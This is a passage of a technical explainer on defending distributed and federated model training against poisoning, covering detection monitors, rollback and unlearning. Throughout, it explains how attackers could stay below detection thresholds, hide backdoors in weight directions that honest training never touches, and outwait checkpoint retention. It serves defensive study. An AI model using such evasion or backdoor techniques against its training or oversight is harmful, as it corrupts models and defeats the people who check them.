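Neither aggregation rules nor Gauntlet examines the activations and gradients that pipeline workers pass to one another. In SENTINEL, the system that Dolatabadi and colleagues built, trusted verifiers monitor these signals. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average m of the activations and updates it at every step:

m(new) = 0.9·m(old) + 0.1·(the workers' average at this step)

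It does the same for activation gradients, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It then uses four measures of how far each worker's signal is from the running average, including the mean absolute difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign.

The verifier sets its thresholds from the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of recent normal distances. Suppose those percentiles are 0.9 and 1.1 and the median is 1.0. The range is 0.2, and with the usual multiplier of 1.5, the verifier flags any distance that differs from the median by 0.3 or more. SENTINEL adjusts the multiplier during training to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

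When a verifier flags a signal, the affected workers receive the stored average gradient on the backward pass instead of the corrupted one. Training continues, and the attacker sees no sign of detection. SENTINEL bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if a distance is 100 times the threshold. It cancels one violation after every 100 clean steps, so a worker that misbehaved once every 101 steps would never reach five. The verifier could still replace the signals it flagged.

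Dolatabadi and colleagues tested more than 75 attack set-ups. They summarise accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accused workers who were guilty) and recall (the share of guilty workers whom SENTINEL caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows some results for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, whose loss without attacks was 3.82.

| What the attackers did | Share of attackers caught | Average steps until a ban | Final loss with SENTINEL |
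|---|---|---|---|
| Sent gradients of all ones | 100% | 1 | 3.82 |
| Sent activations of all zeros | 100% | 6.5 | 3.81 |
| Reversed the sign of 30% of activation entries | 100% | 71 | 3.84 |
| Sent noise with the mean and spread of the true gradients | 79% | 211 | 3.94 |
| Reversed the sign of 1% of gradient entries | None | No bans | 3.99 |

The paper reports F1 above 90% in its introduction and above 85% in its conclusion, but some of its results are lower. F1 was 79.6% for the largest model tested, which had 4 billion parameters and was trained on 176 workers. SENTINEL missed almost a third of the attackers in that test, though the final loss was only 0.05 above that of a clean run. When attackers sent old activations during training of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, more than 60% of the workers SENTINEL flagged as attackers were honest.

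SENTINEL depends on comparison over time. When Dolatabadi and colleagues replaced the running average with the current step's average in one test, more than three quarters of the accusations were against honest workers, and the loss ended at 6.25. With the running average, SENTINEL caught every attacker without a false accusation, and the loss was 3.83. It also caught attackers who knew the method and kept their own running averages to imitate normal signals.

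Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too weak to detect do little harm. They prove that, with a fixed threshold, undetected corruption can shift the end point of training only by an amount proportional to that threshold. This is reassuring about sabotage but less so about backdoors, which need not move the model far and are outside the scope of their work.

SENTINEL also depends on an honest majority at every stage and a warm-up with only honest workers, which lasted 1,000 steps in the tests. Dolatabadi and colleagues put the cost of a verifier at about $0.15 an hour on Amazon's cloud, compared with $1.21 for a worker with a GPU.

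### Recomputing a sample of the work

Repeating every worker's calculation would expose any deviation, but Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that this would halve the training speed. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022) developed BTARD, a protocol with less overhead in which contributors check random samples of one another's work without a trusted server.

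All the contributors use the same public dataset, and a public random seed determines which examples each must train on. Before sharing its gradient, a contributor publishes a hash, a short code that changes if the gradient does, so it cannot alter the gradient later. The group then generates a random number, which no member can predict or control, to determine which contributors act as validators and whom they check. A validator skips its own training work for a step and recomputes the gradient of the contributor it is checking. If the result does not match the hash, the validator makes an accusation, everyone repeats the calculation, and the group expels whichever of the two was wrong. Centred clipping limits the damage that undetected attackers can do in each step.

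In a given step, an honest validator checks a particular attacker with a probability of about m(1 − δ)/n, where m is the number of validators, n is the number of contributors, and δ is the share of contributors who are dishonest. With one validator and seven attackers among 16 contributors, this probability is 3.5%, so an attacker could cheat about 28 times on average before a check caught it.

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* reports tests with exactly this mix of contributors on an image classifier. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then all attacked at every step. The group usually expelled all seven within 150 steps. With two validators, which used an eighth of the computing power, the model regained its earlier accuracy after every type of attack. The language model ALBERT-large also recovered, much faster than it could have reached the same loss from scratch.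 Both models recovered by continuing to train without the attackers. Further training directly counteracts attacks that raise the loss, but not a backdoor that leaves the loss unchanged. The tests did not include such a backdoor.

BTARD detects contributors who train correctly on poisoned data, as well as those who forge updates, because contributors cannot choose their own examples. This also makes it unsuitable for federated learning, where contributors train on their own private data. Comparing hashes also requires different machines to produce exactly the same gradient. In a run like Covenant-72B, a full check would mean repeating all 30 steps of a contributor's local training.

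### Newcomers and fake identities

Expelling an attacker achieves little if it can return under another name or run enough identities to form a majority. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore propose a probation period. A newcomer computes gradients and publishes their hashes, but the group leaves its work out of the model until randomly chosen validators have approved T of its entries. During this time, the newcomer cannot validate others, and the group expels it for a single missing or wrong entry. The group admits at most one newcomer to probation for every two trusted contributors, and other newcomers wait in a queue.

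Suppose an attacker with one GPU divides its time equally between two identities, each of which must pass T = 10 checks to be trusted. Each identity has a (1/2)¹⁰ chance, or about 0.1%, of passing them all. The expected number of trusted identities is therefore about 0.002, compared with one if the attacker had used the GPU honestly for a single identity. Influence then depends on computing power, so registering more identities does not help.

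Probation has to last long enough for the model to recover from one attack before the expelled attackers can return. Gorbunov and colleagues found that a tenth of the total training time was more than three times the longest recovery in their main tests. They describe the scheme as a heuristic and prove no guarantee for it. An attacker willing to do the honest work again can always come back. Attackers selected as validators can also approve one another without checking anything, which frees some computing power for extra identities.

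### Why detection takes many rounds

The more closely an attacker imitates honest work, the more evidence the operator needs. Suppose honest values for a weight average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, while an attacker's values have the same spread but average 0.8. No single value gives the attacker away. Over T rounds of independent values, the uncertainty in a contributor's average shrinks to 2/√T, so a difference of 0.2 reaches four times the uncertainty only after 1,600 rounds. In general, detecting a shift Δ against noise σ at k times the uncertainty takes

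T = (kσ/Δ)²

rounds. An attacker that halves its shift gains four times as many rounds, so its total push before detection doubles, unless honest training cancels some of it along the way. A monitor that combines evidence from many weights can decide sooner, but it still needs longer to detect a weaker push.

An operator that acted on less evidence would expel more honest contributors. With 128 workers and a false-alarm rate of 1% per worker and step, about one honest worker would trigger an alarm at every step. SENTINEL therefore waits for repeated violations. Random checks also add a delay, since an attacker can cheat until someone checks it. With a backdoor, the evidence may not accumulate at all.

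Before the attacker is caught, honest contributors keep training the damaged model. Expelling the attacker prevents further malicious updates, but those already accepted remain in the weights, along with the honest training built on them.

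## What does restoring an old checkpoint throw away?

Plain rollback returns the whole run to a point before the attack. The operator first stops training, because it will have to discard any further rounds too. It then identifies the contributor responsible and the round in which that contributor sent its first bad update. It loads the newest checkpoint from before that round, including the optimiser state, the position in the data and the random seeds. Finally, it bars that contributor and resumes training with the others.

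If the checkpoint was saved before the first bad update, restoring it removes all effects of the attack from the model, but also discards the honest contributors' work since the checkpoint was saved.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 contributors train a model, and the operator saves a checkpoint every 100 rounds. One contributor starts poisoning the training in round 1,131, and the operator catches it after round 1,480. The last checkpoint before the attack is from round 1,100, so restoring it discards the 380 rounds from 1,101 to 1,480.

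Nearly all the discarded work was valid. The 100 contributors sent 3,000 valid updates in the 30 rounds before the attack, and the 99 honest ones sent another 34,650 during the 350 rounds of the attack. The operator therefore discards 37,650 valid updates to remove 350 bad ones. It can't simply add the valid updates to the restored model, because from round 1,132 onwards honest contributors were computing their updates on a poisoned model.

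More frequent checkpoints would not have helped much. If the operator had saved a checkpoint after every round, it could have returned to round 1,130 and kept 30 more rounds. The other 350 rounds are the detection delay, and plain rollback discards them under any checkpoint schedule. With a checkpoint every c rounds and a detection delay of d rounds, plain rollback discards at least d rounds and at most d + c − 1, which here is between 350 and 449.

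Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, worked out how often to save when hardware errors come to light late. Saving often takes time, while saving rarely means repeating more work after each error. If a save takes S minutes and errors occur every M minutes on average, the best interval is roughly

√(2SM)

With a two-minute save and one error every ten days (14,400 minutes), the formula gives a checkpoint interval of 240 minutes, or four hours. The formula leaves out the detection delay because it adds the same loss per error however often the operator saves. In this example, each error loses an average of two hours of training because of the gap between checkpoints, plus another 24 hours if detection takes a day.

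### How long to keep old checkpoints

Checkpoints of large models take up a lot of storage, so operators delete old ones. If the operator in the example had kept only the last three, from rounds 1,200, 1,300 and 1,400, all of them would have contained bad updates, and the operator would have had to retrain from scratch.

The last clean state is d rounds old when the operator discovers the attack, and the nearest earlier checkpoint can be up to c − 1 rounds older still. The operator therefore has to keep every checkpoint until it is at least d + c − 1 rounds old. Put as a number of checkpoints, it saves at most d/c (rounded up) during the attack, all of them contaminated, and needs one more from before it:

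k = ⌈d/c⌉ + 1

For a delay of 350 rounds and a checkpoint every 100, k is 5. Four would have been enough in the example only because of when the attack began. If it had begun in round 1,200 and been detected after round 1,549, the four newest checkpoints would all have been bad. When the delay is no longer than the interval, the formula gives two checkpoints, the same number that *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) gives for computing errors in general.

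The trouble is that nobody knows d in advance. Aupy and colleagues treat it as random. If delays follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, then the chance that a newly discovered error is older than all of the last k checkpoints is at most

e^(−(k−1)c/μ)

With an average detection delay of 350 rounds, an operator who keeps five checkpoints has up to a 32% risk that none of them is clean. Reducing that risk below 1% requires 18 checkpoints. These figures assume that the delay is random. An attacker who knows how long the operator keeps checkpoints could plant a backdoor and then behave well until the last clean checkpoint has been deleted.

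Keeping a few much older checkpoints costs little in storage and limits how much training is lost when an attack is discovered late. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on training six open language models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and deleted most of them over time, but usually kept one for every 5,000 steps. On such a schedule, recovering from an attack discovered very late would discard the steps since the attack began and up to about 5,000 steps from before it, instead of the whole run.

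The operator also needs to know when the attack began. Cao and colleagues point out that the operator usually doesn't, so may be unable to pick a clean checkpoint even if one exists. The cautious choice is to restore a checkpoint from before the attacker's first contribution of any kind. If the contributor in the example had joined in round 400, the operator would have to restore round 300 and discard 1,180 rounds. If it had been there from the start, plain rollback would mean retraining from scratch.

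### Restoring the optimiser with the weights

How much of an attack survives in the optimiser state depends on how quickly old gradients fade from Adam's running averages. With typical settings, Adam updates its momentum m for each weight by

m(new) = 0.9·m(old) + 0.1·g

where g is the new gradient. It then lowers the weight by η·m/√v, where v is the running average of squared gradients.

Suppose an attack has held the average gradient for one weight at −1 when it should have been +1, so the momentum m is −1 and v is 1. The operator restores the clean weight and expels the attacker but keeps the current optimiser state. In the next round the gradient is +1, but m is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, so the weight still moves in the attacker's direction. If the gradient stays at +1, this continues for six rounds in total, and the old momentum eventually leaves the weight 18 full steps away from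 where clean momentum would have taken it.

One very large gradient can also distort Adam's momentum and variance estimates for many steps. *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (2026) shows that t steps after a spike of size M, its remaining contribution is proportional to β₁ᵗM in the momentum and β₂ᵗM² in the variance, where β₁ and β₂ are Adam's decay rates. With the common setting β₂ = 0.999, a gradient 100 times the normal size of 1 raises the variance estimate from 1 to about 11, which cuts later steps for that weight to less than a third of their normal size. The excess variance takes about 700 steps to halve.

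*Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) describes a controller that restores the weights and the optimiser state together. The controller tests every proposed update on 16 fixed examples before accepting it. If the loss exceeds its recent average by more than a set tolerance, the controller returns to the last accepted state. The experiments used a small image classifier and a character-level text model, with the gradients multiplied by 300 for ten steps of a 250-step run. Because the check comes before acceptance, each rejection discards only one step. But the check catches only damage that immediately raises the loss on those 16 examples, so it would miss a backdoor or gradual poisoning.

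In an open run, some of the old optimiser state may have left with the contributors who held it. The operator can then restore the weights and restart the optimiser from scratch. *SPAM* (2025) proposes a similar reset for ordinary gradient spikes, clearing both of Adam's averages at regular intervals and bringing the learning rate back up over 150 steps. The K2 Team discarded the optimiser state when it changed the training data partway through its largest run, then raised the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps. The loss initially rose from 0.88 to 1.10. Because the data also changed, these figures don't show how much of the increase came from the reset.

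### Why a crash calls for the opposite choice

A machine crash loses work but leaves the saved checkpoints sound, so the best one to restore is the newest, which preserves the most progress. After poisoning, the newest checkpoint may be the worst choice because it contains the most bad updates. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026), a system for finding faulty machines in large training jobs, allows for both cases. It resumes from recent checkpoints in memory if checks have confirmed their numbers, and otherwise from the latest checkpoint that has passed such a check.

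Some methods for recovering from crashes need no checkpoint at all. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, present CheckFree, which deals with the loss of an entire pipeline stage. (The same three researchers ran the reinforcement-learning attacks described earlier.) They estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model with its optimiser state takes up about 700 GB and needs more than 20 minutes to save. CheckFree instead rebuilds the missing stage from the current weights of the stages on either side:

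W(i) = (a·W(i−1) + b·W(i+1)) / (a + b)

Here a and b are the squared sizes of the two neighbours' latest gradients, so the neighbour that is still changing more has more influence. If the neighbours' values for a weight are 2 and 5, and a and b are 1 and 3, the new weight is 17/4, or 4.25. The result only approximates the lost stage, but it works because neighbouring layers of a language model have partly overlapping functions. A learning rate 10% above normal helps the new stage catch up.

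The first and last stages have only one neighbour each, so an extended version called CheckFree+ swaps the first two stages, and the last two, on half of the training batches. This trains each neighbour to perform the outer stage's function, and the operator can copy the neighbour if the outer stage fails.

Blagoev and colleagues tested both versions on models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, with simulated network delays and a 5% to 16% chance per hour that a stage would fail. Gensyn's *CheckFree*, a short account of the work, reports a speed-up of up to 1.6 times over ordinary checkpointing. The models learned less per step than in a run without failures, but the time saved more than made up for it.

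CheckFree works only if the neighbouring stages are undamaged. After an attack on a pipeline, those stages have been training on the attacker's false activations and gradients, so averaging their weights would copy the damage into the new stage. Averaging might still help against a backdoor confined to one stage, such as the one in Gensyn's experiment on Llama, because it would replace all the attacker's weights. The CheckFree tests covered only crashes.

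### Rolling back after a loss spike

The best record of what rollback throws away in large language-model training comes from runs with no known attacker. These runs have loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, had about 20. According to *COPUS* (2026), PaLM's engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it. Meta's OPT team lowered the learning rate before restarting.

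Skipping a batch, like expelling a contributor, is based on the assumption that the input was at fault. Newer evidence suggests that this is often wrong for loss spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports a test that skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent values and went back to an earlier optimiser state, but more spikes followed. The paper attributes them to an instability in the weights and optimiser state, which skipping a batch does not remove.

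*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a similar experience. Simple rollbacks helped for a while, but the spikes came back. DeepSeek's developers linked them to extreme values in the layers that send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. Their system now makes a short rollback after a spike, then temporarily uses slightly older weights to decide where the tokens go. This prevented the spikes with little overhead, although the developers do not fully understand why it works.

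Other teams have become more selective about rolling back. *K2-V2* (2025), on the predecessor of K2-Horizon, reports rolling back only for wide spikes, which last many steps, and letting narrow ones pass. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, describes skipping the affected update and mixing its data back in later, so the run keeps both its recent progress and the data. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes averaging several checkpoints from before a spike and resuming from the result. In a test on a small model, resuming from an average of three checkpoints got training past a collapse.

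K2-Horizon gives the most detailed figures. Every 30 minutes, a monitor checked the recent losses of the 375-billion-parameter model. It triggered a restart if the loss had stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once. The run usually went back to the latest checkpoint, but in 40 cases it went back further, and 35 of those followed a spike. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens. That was only 2% of its training phase, because the problem had shown up quickly. The monitor checked only the training loss, so it could miss a backdoor that left the loss unchanged.

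A checkpoint from just before the visible damage can already contain the cause. Near step 199,555 of the same run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and the spike came back in almost the same place in five of the six attempts that got that far. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point. Soon afterwards it got stuck again and resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, until a rollback to step 200,000 allowed it to continue. The K2 Team chose not to limit such repeats, because engineers can see from repeated failures at one step that a checkpoint needs their attention.

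### Forcing a run to roll back

An attacker could cause such a stall on purpose. Suppose the operator in the worked example has returned to round 1,100, and a second malicious contributor starts attacking in round 1,151 and is caught after round 1,500. The newest clean checkpoint is still round 1,100, so everyone's last 400 rounds of training are lost. If the attacker has enough identities and always attacks before the operator can save another clean checkpoint, the run never gets past round 1,100.

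Saving more often would preserve the good rounds between attacks, but no more than that. If each attack starts after h good rounds and takes d rounds to detect, the share of the work that survives is at most

h/(h + d)

With 50 good rounds and a delay of 350 rounds, the operator keeps one eighth of the work. Keeping 90% would take 3,150 good rounds between attacks.

If expulsion is permanent, attackers can force at most one rollback per identity, so seven attackers can force at most seven by attacking one at a time. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* requires replacement identities to do honest work during a probation period. Its protocol also limits the damage from accusations that nobody can check, such as a claim that another contributor failed to send its data. Any contributor can have another removed, but must leave as well. Each time attackers do this, the group loses at least one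 attacker and at most one honest contributor, so the attackers' share falls if they are in the minority. With seven attackers among 16 contributors, removing one attacker and one honest contributor reduces that share from 43.8% to 42.9%.

*FedUP* (Romandini, Borcea and colleagues, 2025) addresses forced recovery. Its method repairs a federated model by setting selected weights to zero and then training for a few more rounds. To stop attackers from triggering repairs constantly, the server waits a minimum number of rounds between them, then deals with all the attackers it has caught since the last one together. *FedUP* suggests waiting ten rounds, since the models tested usually regained their accuracy within a few.

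The rule is less useful for plain rollback, although removing several attackers together replaces several rollbacks with one. If each attack takes 350 rounds to detect, attackers who take turns are already more than ten rounds apart, so the limit never applies. A much longer wait would leave the model poisoned in the meantime, and the operator would later have to discard the rounds trained during the wait.

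The operator can also choose not to roll back. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (2019) treats correcting past faults as optional. It argues that training reaches the same solution from any starting point, so bad gradients do no lasting harm once a worker stops sending them. The recoveries in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* are consistent with this argument, and if the operator keeps training after an attack that raises the loss, the attacker can't use it to force a rollback. But the argument assumes a single solution, and a large neural network has many, some of which may contain the backdoor.

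## Can a bad update be taken out of the current model directly?

An operator that has kept the attacker's updates could subtract them from the current model instead of restoring an older one. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) lists both subtraction and rollback as ways to recover from malicious contributors. Such methods belong to machine unlearning, the removal of particular data or contributors from a trained model.

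Subtracting a bad update would remove its effect exactly if the honest contributors would have sent the same updates without the attack. They usually would not have, because updates computed on a contaminated model already respond to the damage.

### How later training changes the damage

Two runs, one clean and one attacked, differ only in one bad update. The clean run has weights w, and the attacked run has weights w + δ, where δ (delta) is the disturbance from the bad update. From then on, every contributor is honest and both runs use the same data. If g(w) is the average honest gradient at w and η is the step size, the next round takes the clean run to w − ηg(w) and the attacked run to w + δ − ηg(w + δ).

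The gap between the runs now depends on how much the gradient differs between w and w + δ. For a small δ,

g(w + δ) ≈ g(w) + Hδ

Here H is the curvature of the honest loss, meaning the rate at which its gradient changes as the weights change. For a single weight, H is one number, the second derivative of the loss. For many weights it is a matrix (the Hessian), and the entry in row i and column j gives the change in the gradient for weight i per unit change in weight j. The gap after one honest round is therefore

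δ − ηHδ = (I − ηH)δ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Every further round multiplies the gap by another factor of this kind, with H measured at that round's weights. After k rounds it is

δ(k) ≈ (I − ηH(k)) ··· (I − ηH(2)) (I − ηH(1)) δ

This holds to first order, ignoring terms in δ² and higher, and assumes plain averaging and the simplest optimiser. If the operator now subtracts the original δ, the model is off by δ(k) − δ.

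Suppose a single weight has curvature 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and a bad update shifts the weight by −5. Each honest step multiplies the remaining shift by 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, so after 20 steps about 12% of it remains, or −0.61. Subtracting the original update at that point adds 5 to the weight and leaves an error of about +4.39, about seven times as large as the error from doing nothing. From the seventh honest step onward, subtraction increases the error because less than half of the shift remains.

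The outcome depends heavily on the curvature:

| Curvature | Shift left after 20 honest steps | Error after subtracting the original −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.61 | +4.39 |
| 0.1 | −4.09 | +0.91 |
| 0 | −5.00 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −6.10 | −1.10 |

If the curvature is zero, honest training leaves the damage unchanged and subtracting δ removes it exactly. Negative curvature, as near the top of a hill, means that honest training drives the two runs further apart, so subtracting δ removes too little. A neural network has directions of all these kinds at once, so subtracting a fixed fraction of δ cannot fix the problem.

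A long attack makes the mismatch larger. Suppose the attacker shifts the weight with curvature 1 by −0.5 per round for 350 rounds, the detection delay in the rollback example. The total shift settles at −5, where honest training undoes 0.5 per round. But the attacker's pushes add up to −175, and subtracting them all would leave an error of about +170.

The right amount to subtract is δ(k), but calculating it requires H. For a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries. Software can calculate the product Hδ without writing out the matrix, but this requires unpoisoned data, and repeating it for every round takes about as much computation as retraining. In federated learning, the server does not have the data.

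### Damage that honest training never touches

A backdoor can come close to the zero-curvature case. For example, a simple model might multiply each pixel of an image by a weight and add up the results. If one corner pixel is black (zero) in every honest image, its weight has no effect on the honest loss, so the gradient and the curvature for that weight are both zero. An attacker can then give the weight any value and use a white corner pixel as the trigger, and honest training will never change the weight back. Real networks use the same weights for many purposes, so the curvature in a backdoor's direction is more likely to be small than exactly zero, and the backdoor may slowly fade.

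Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, derived the same product of factors for federated learning, averaged over the contributors in each round and multiplied over their local steps. They concluded that an attack lasts when δ lies in the kernel of H, the set of directions in which the honest gradient does not change. They tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, with attackers who trained the model to misclassify particular pictures. When the attack worked, Hδ was close to zero. More than 60% of the entries of H were zero at most training steps, which gives an attacker many such directions to use. Sun and colleagues also built a stronger attack that steers δ into the kernel.

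Attacks on more pictures, which need more room in the model, faded sooner. When the server used the median, an attack on ten pictures wore off in five to eight rounds. An attack on one picture lasted more than ten rounds. In both cases, half of the contributors in each attacked round were malicious. Attacks were also harder to remove when contributors held different kinds of pictures. Sun and colleagues attribute this to each device training only some of the weights.

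Their defence adds noise to the model rather than subtracting the bad update. During local training, each honest contributor estimates the curvature of the loss for every weight from the change between successive updates, then adds random noise to the weights where the curvature is small. This barely affects the honest loss but disrupts what the attacker stored in those weights. In tests on Fashion-MNIST and a second image dataset, the defence ended the misclassification within one round when contributors had similar data and within five rounds when they did not, while reducing ordinary accuracy by less than 5%. Ending it within two rounds when the data differed reduced accuracy by up to 15%.

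The server cannot run this defence alone, because H depends on the contributors' private data. The tests did not include backdoors with a trigger, but the defence may work against them too, because its derivation does not rely on assumptions about the attacker's aim.

### Subtracting everything an attacker sent

Even with zero curvature, subtraction is exact only if the operator knows δ. The attacker's stored update is a poor substitute for δ because it usually also contains some ordinary training, which subtraction would remove too.

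The aggregation rule can cause a further error. In the earlier trimmed-mean example, the attackers lowered the average even though the rule discarded both their values. Subtracting their share of the average would change nothing, because that share was zero. To find δ, the operator would have to apply the rule again to that round's stored updates without the attackers' updates, and compare the result with the original.

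In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) subtract the attacker's past updates from the model and then repair the damage. According to *Streamlined Federated Unlearning* (2024), the subtraction removes the backdoor but lowers performance. The repair uses knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. The teacher is the original model, which still contains the backdoor, but the backdoor should not come back as long as none of the examples used in this step contains the trigger. Wu and colleagues report that the method removes backdoors completely and maintains performance.

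*FedTrident* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2026) uses subtraction without distillation as the last part of a defence for cars that jointly train a model to recognise road conditions. The attackers label photographs of dangerous roads as safe, for example water-covered roads as dry. The attack uses no trigger, so the attack success rate here is the share of photographs of the dangerous condition that the model classifies as the safe one.

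In each round, a filter looks at the output-layer weights most affected by the false labels, sorts the updates into two groups and discards the group that looks poisoned. Every contributor has a rating, which starts at 0.80 and rises by 0.05 each time an update passes. Consecutive failures cost 0.15, then 0.30, then 0.45, so a newcomer that fails three times in a row drops to zero and the server expels it. The server then corrects the model:

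w(new) = w − U/M

U is the sum of the expelled contributor's updates that passed the filter, each measured as new weights minus old ones. M is the average number of updates the server combined in those rounds. If the accepted updates for one weight add up to 3 and M is 15, the server subtracts 0.2 from that weight. The server only has to store one running total per contributor.

The full version of this formula has a correction term for every round, because training would have taken a different path without the attacker. Liu and Papadimitratos drop these terms, arguing that they are small if the server expels the attacker early. But each round in their tests contained roughly 30 local steps, since each contributor made three passes over about 590 images in batches of 64. At their learning rate of 0.03, a single round of honest training would shrink a disturbance in a direction with curvature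 1 by about 60%. The approximation is therefore safe only for flat directions, even when detection is fast.

The tests simulated 100 contributors, 30 of them malicious, with 20 taking part in each of 60 rounds. They covered three classification tasks and six types of network. Without a defence, the attack raised the average success rate from about 5% to 41%. FedTrident reduced it to 3.4%, on average 4.5 percentage points below the best earlier defence. None of those earlier defences repairs the model, so the tests did not compare subtraction with other kinds of repair.

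A separate test adds the parts of FedTrident one at a time, which isolates the effect of subtraction. These are the results for one network, ResNet-18, with attackers who labelled water as dry:

| Set-up | Water recognised as water | Water classified as dry | Accuracy on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.3% | 5.8% | 85.3% |
| Attack, no defence | 44.9% | 30.9% | 72.8% |
| Filter | 61.0% | 14.0% | 83.3% |
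| Filter and expulsion | 75.0% | 3.8% | 84.7% |
| Filter, expulsion and subtraction | 88.0% | 1.7% | 85.2% |

Across the networks and tasks in this test, expulsion lowered the success rate by 4.6 points on average, and subtraction lowered it by another 2.7. Most of the recovery therefore came from keeping attackers out while honest training continued.

The last row is odd because the repaired model recognises water much better than a model that nobody attacked. Liu and Papadimitratos count this as a gain, but it could be overcorrection. The attackers pushed the model from "water" towards "dry". If that effect had partly faded, subtracting all of it would leave the model biased towards "water". Overcorrection cannot be the whole explanation, though, because with another network, EfficientNet-B1, the defended model already recognised water better than the unattacked one before any subtraction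 (81.6% against 75.7%). A bias towards "water" is fairly harmless in a car, but in other tasks an overcorrection could be as bad as the original error.

### Pushing the model away from the attack

*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FAUN, a method that estimates the harmful direction from the attackers' last few updates instead of adding up their whole history. Besides those updates, FAUN needs only a small set of clean examples, called proxy data, that the server collects itself.

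For each expelled contributor, the server averages the last ten updates into one direction, ḡ. It then looks for a small extra change p that makes this direction as harmful as possible. Among all p no longer than a set limit, it picks the one that maximises

L(w − ḡ − p)

where L is the loss on the proxy data. The search takes 30 small steps. The server averages ḡ + p over all the attackers to get e, a worst-case estimate of the attack. In each of the next ten rounds, it recalculates p, removes e from the model and applies the honest contributors' new updates. Another 40 rounds of ordinary honest training follow.

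The printed formula for the removal step appears to have a sign error. It is

w(new) = w − η·A(honest updates) − e

The search chose p because w − ḡ − p has a high loss, so subtracting e moves the model to a high-loss point. Adding e would match the stated aim of cancelling the attack. If Zhao and colleagues ran the formula as printed, their method damaged the model and then relied on honest training to rebuild it.

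FAUN was tested with 20 contributors, six of them malicious, after 200 rounds of training. On handwritten digits, it raised accuracy from 70.4% after the Trim attack to 96.3%. On the harder CIFAR-10 image dataset, it raised accuracy from 31.3% to 82.2%, compared with 84.5% for retraining from scratch. It also cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 99.8% to 0.5% on digits, from 88.2% to 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.2% to 2.7% on a set of news articles.

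The digit tests also included three older methods, which all restart from the initial model and use stored history. FedRecover is the method of Cao and colleagues. FedEraser retrains with the honest contributors and rescales their new updates to the size of their old ones. Crab is a version of FedEraser that selects which rounds and contributors to use.

| Method | Rounds | Accuracy after Trim attack | Backdoor success rate | Accuracy after backdoor attack | Seconds (Trim / backdoor) |
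|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 50 | 96.3% | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 / 124 |
| FedRecover | 200 | 92.7% | 0.5% | 90.4% | 790 / 744 |
| FedEraser | 200 | 95.3% | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 / 490 |
| Crab | 200 | 93.6% | 0.8% | 93.7% | 376 / 338 |
| Retraining from scratch | 200 | 97.8% | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 / 406 |

FAUN took less than a third as long as retraining, entirely because it ran a quarter as many rounds, though each round took slightly longer. FedRecover and FedEraser were slower than the retraining they were meant to avoid, although retraining is unusually quick in a small test like this one.

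The comparison doesn't include expelling the attackers and continuing honest training for 50 rounds without removing anything. That alone might account for much of FAUN's recovery from the Trim attack, since the attack raises the honest loss. The evidence for the removal step is better with backdoors, where two rounds of removal brought the success rate below 10% and eight brought it below 1%. However, FAUN uses only each attacker's last ten updates, which would contain nothing useful if the attacker planted a backdoor and then behaved honestly for ten rounds.

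Zhao and colleagues also checked for traces of the attackers' data with membership inference, a test that tries to tell whether a model was trained on a given example. After FAUN repaired the damage from the Trim attack, the test was right 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, warn that passing such a test does not prove that the data's influence is gone.

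They devised a stricter test, in which they add faint random noise to some of the examples before training and record it. After unlearning, they measure how the model's loss on each original example responds to small changes in the input, and compare this response with the recorded noise. A model that was never trained on the noise shows no correlation with it on average, so a consistent correlation reveals leftover influence. The test needs only one training run, while accurate membership inference can require training hundreds of extra models.

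Pawelczyk and colleagues applied this test and three kinds of poisoning attack to eight unlearning methods for ordinary, centralised training. They gave each method every poisoned example, which is more than an operator would normally have. They found that none of the eight could undo all the attacks, on either image classifiers or language models, and that the methods offered little advantage over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied greatly with the attack and its setting. One method maintained accuracy with 2,500 mislabelled images but not with 5,000. Neither study tested FAUN, but a low attack success rate on a known trigger is weaker evidence than it looks.

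### Keeping contributions apart from the start

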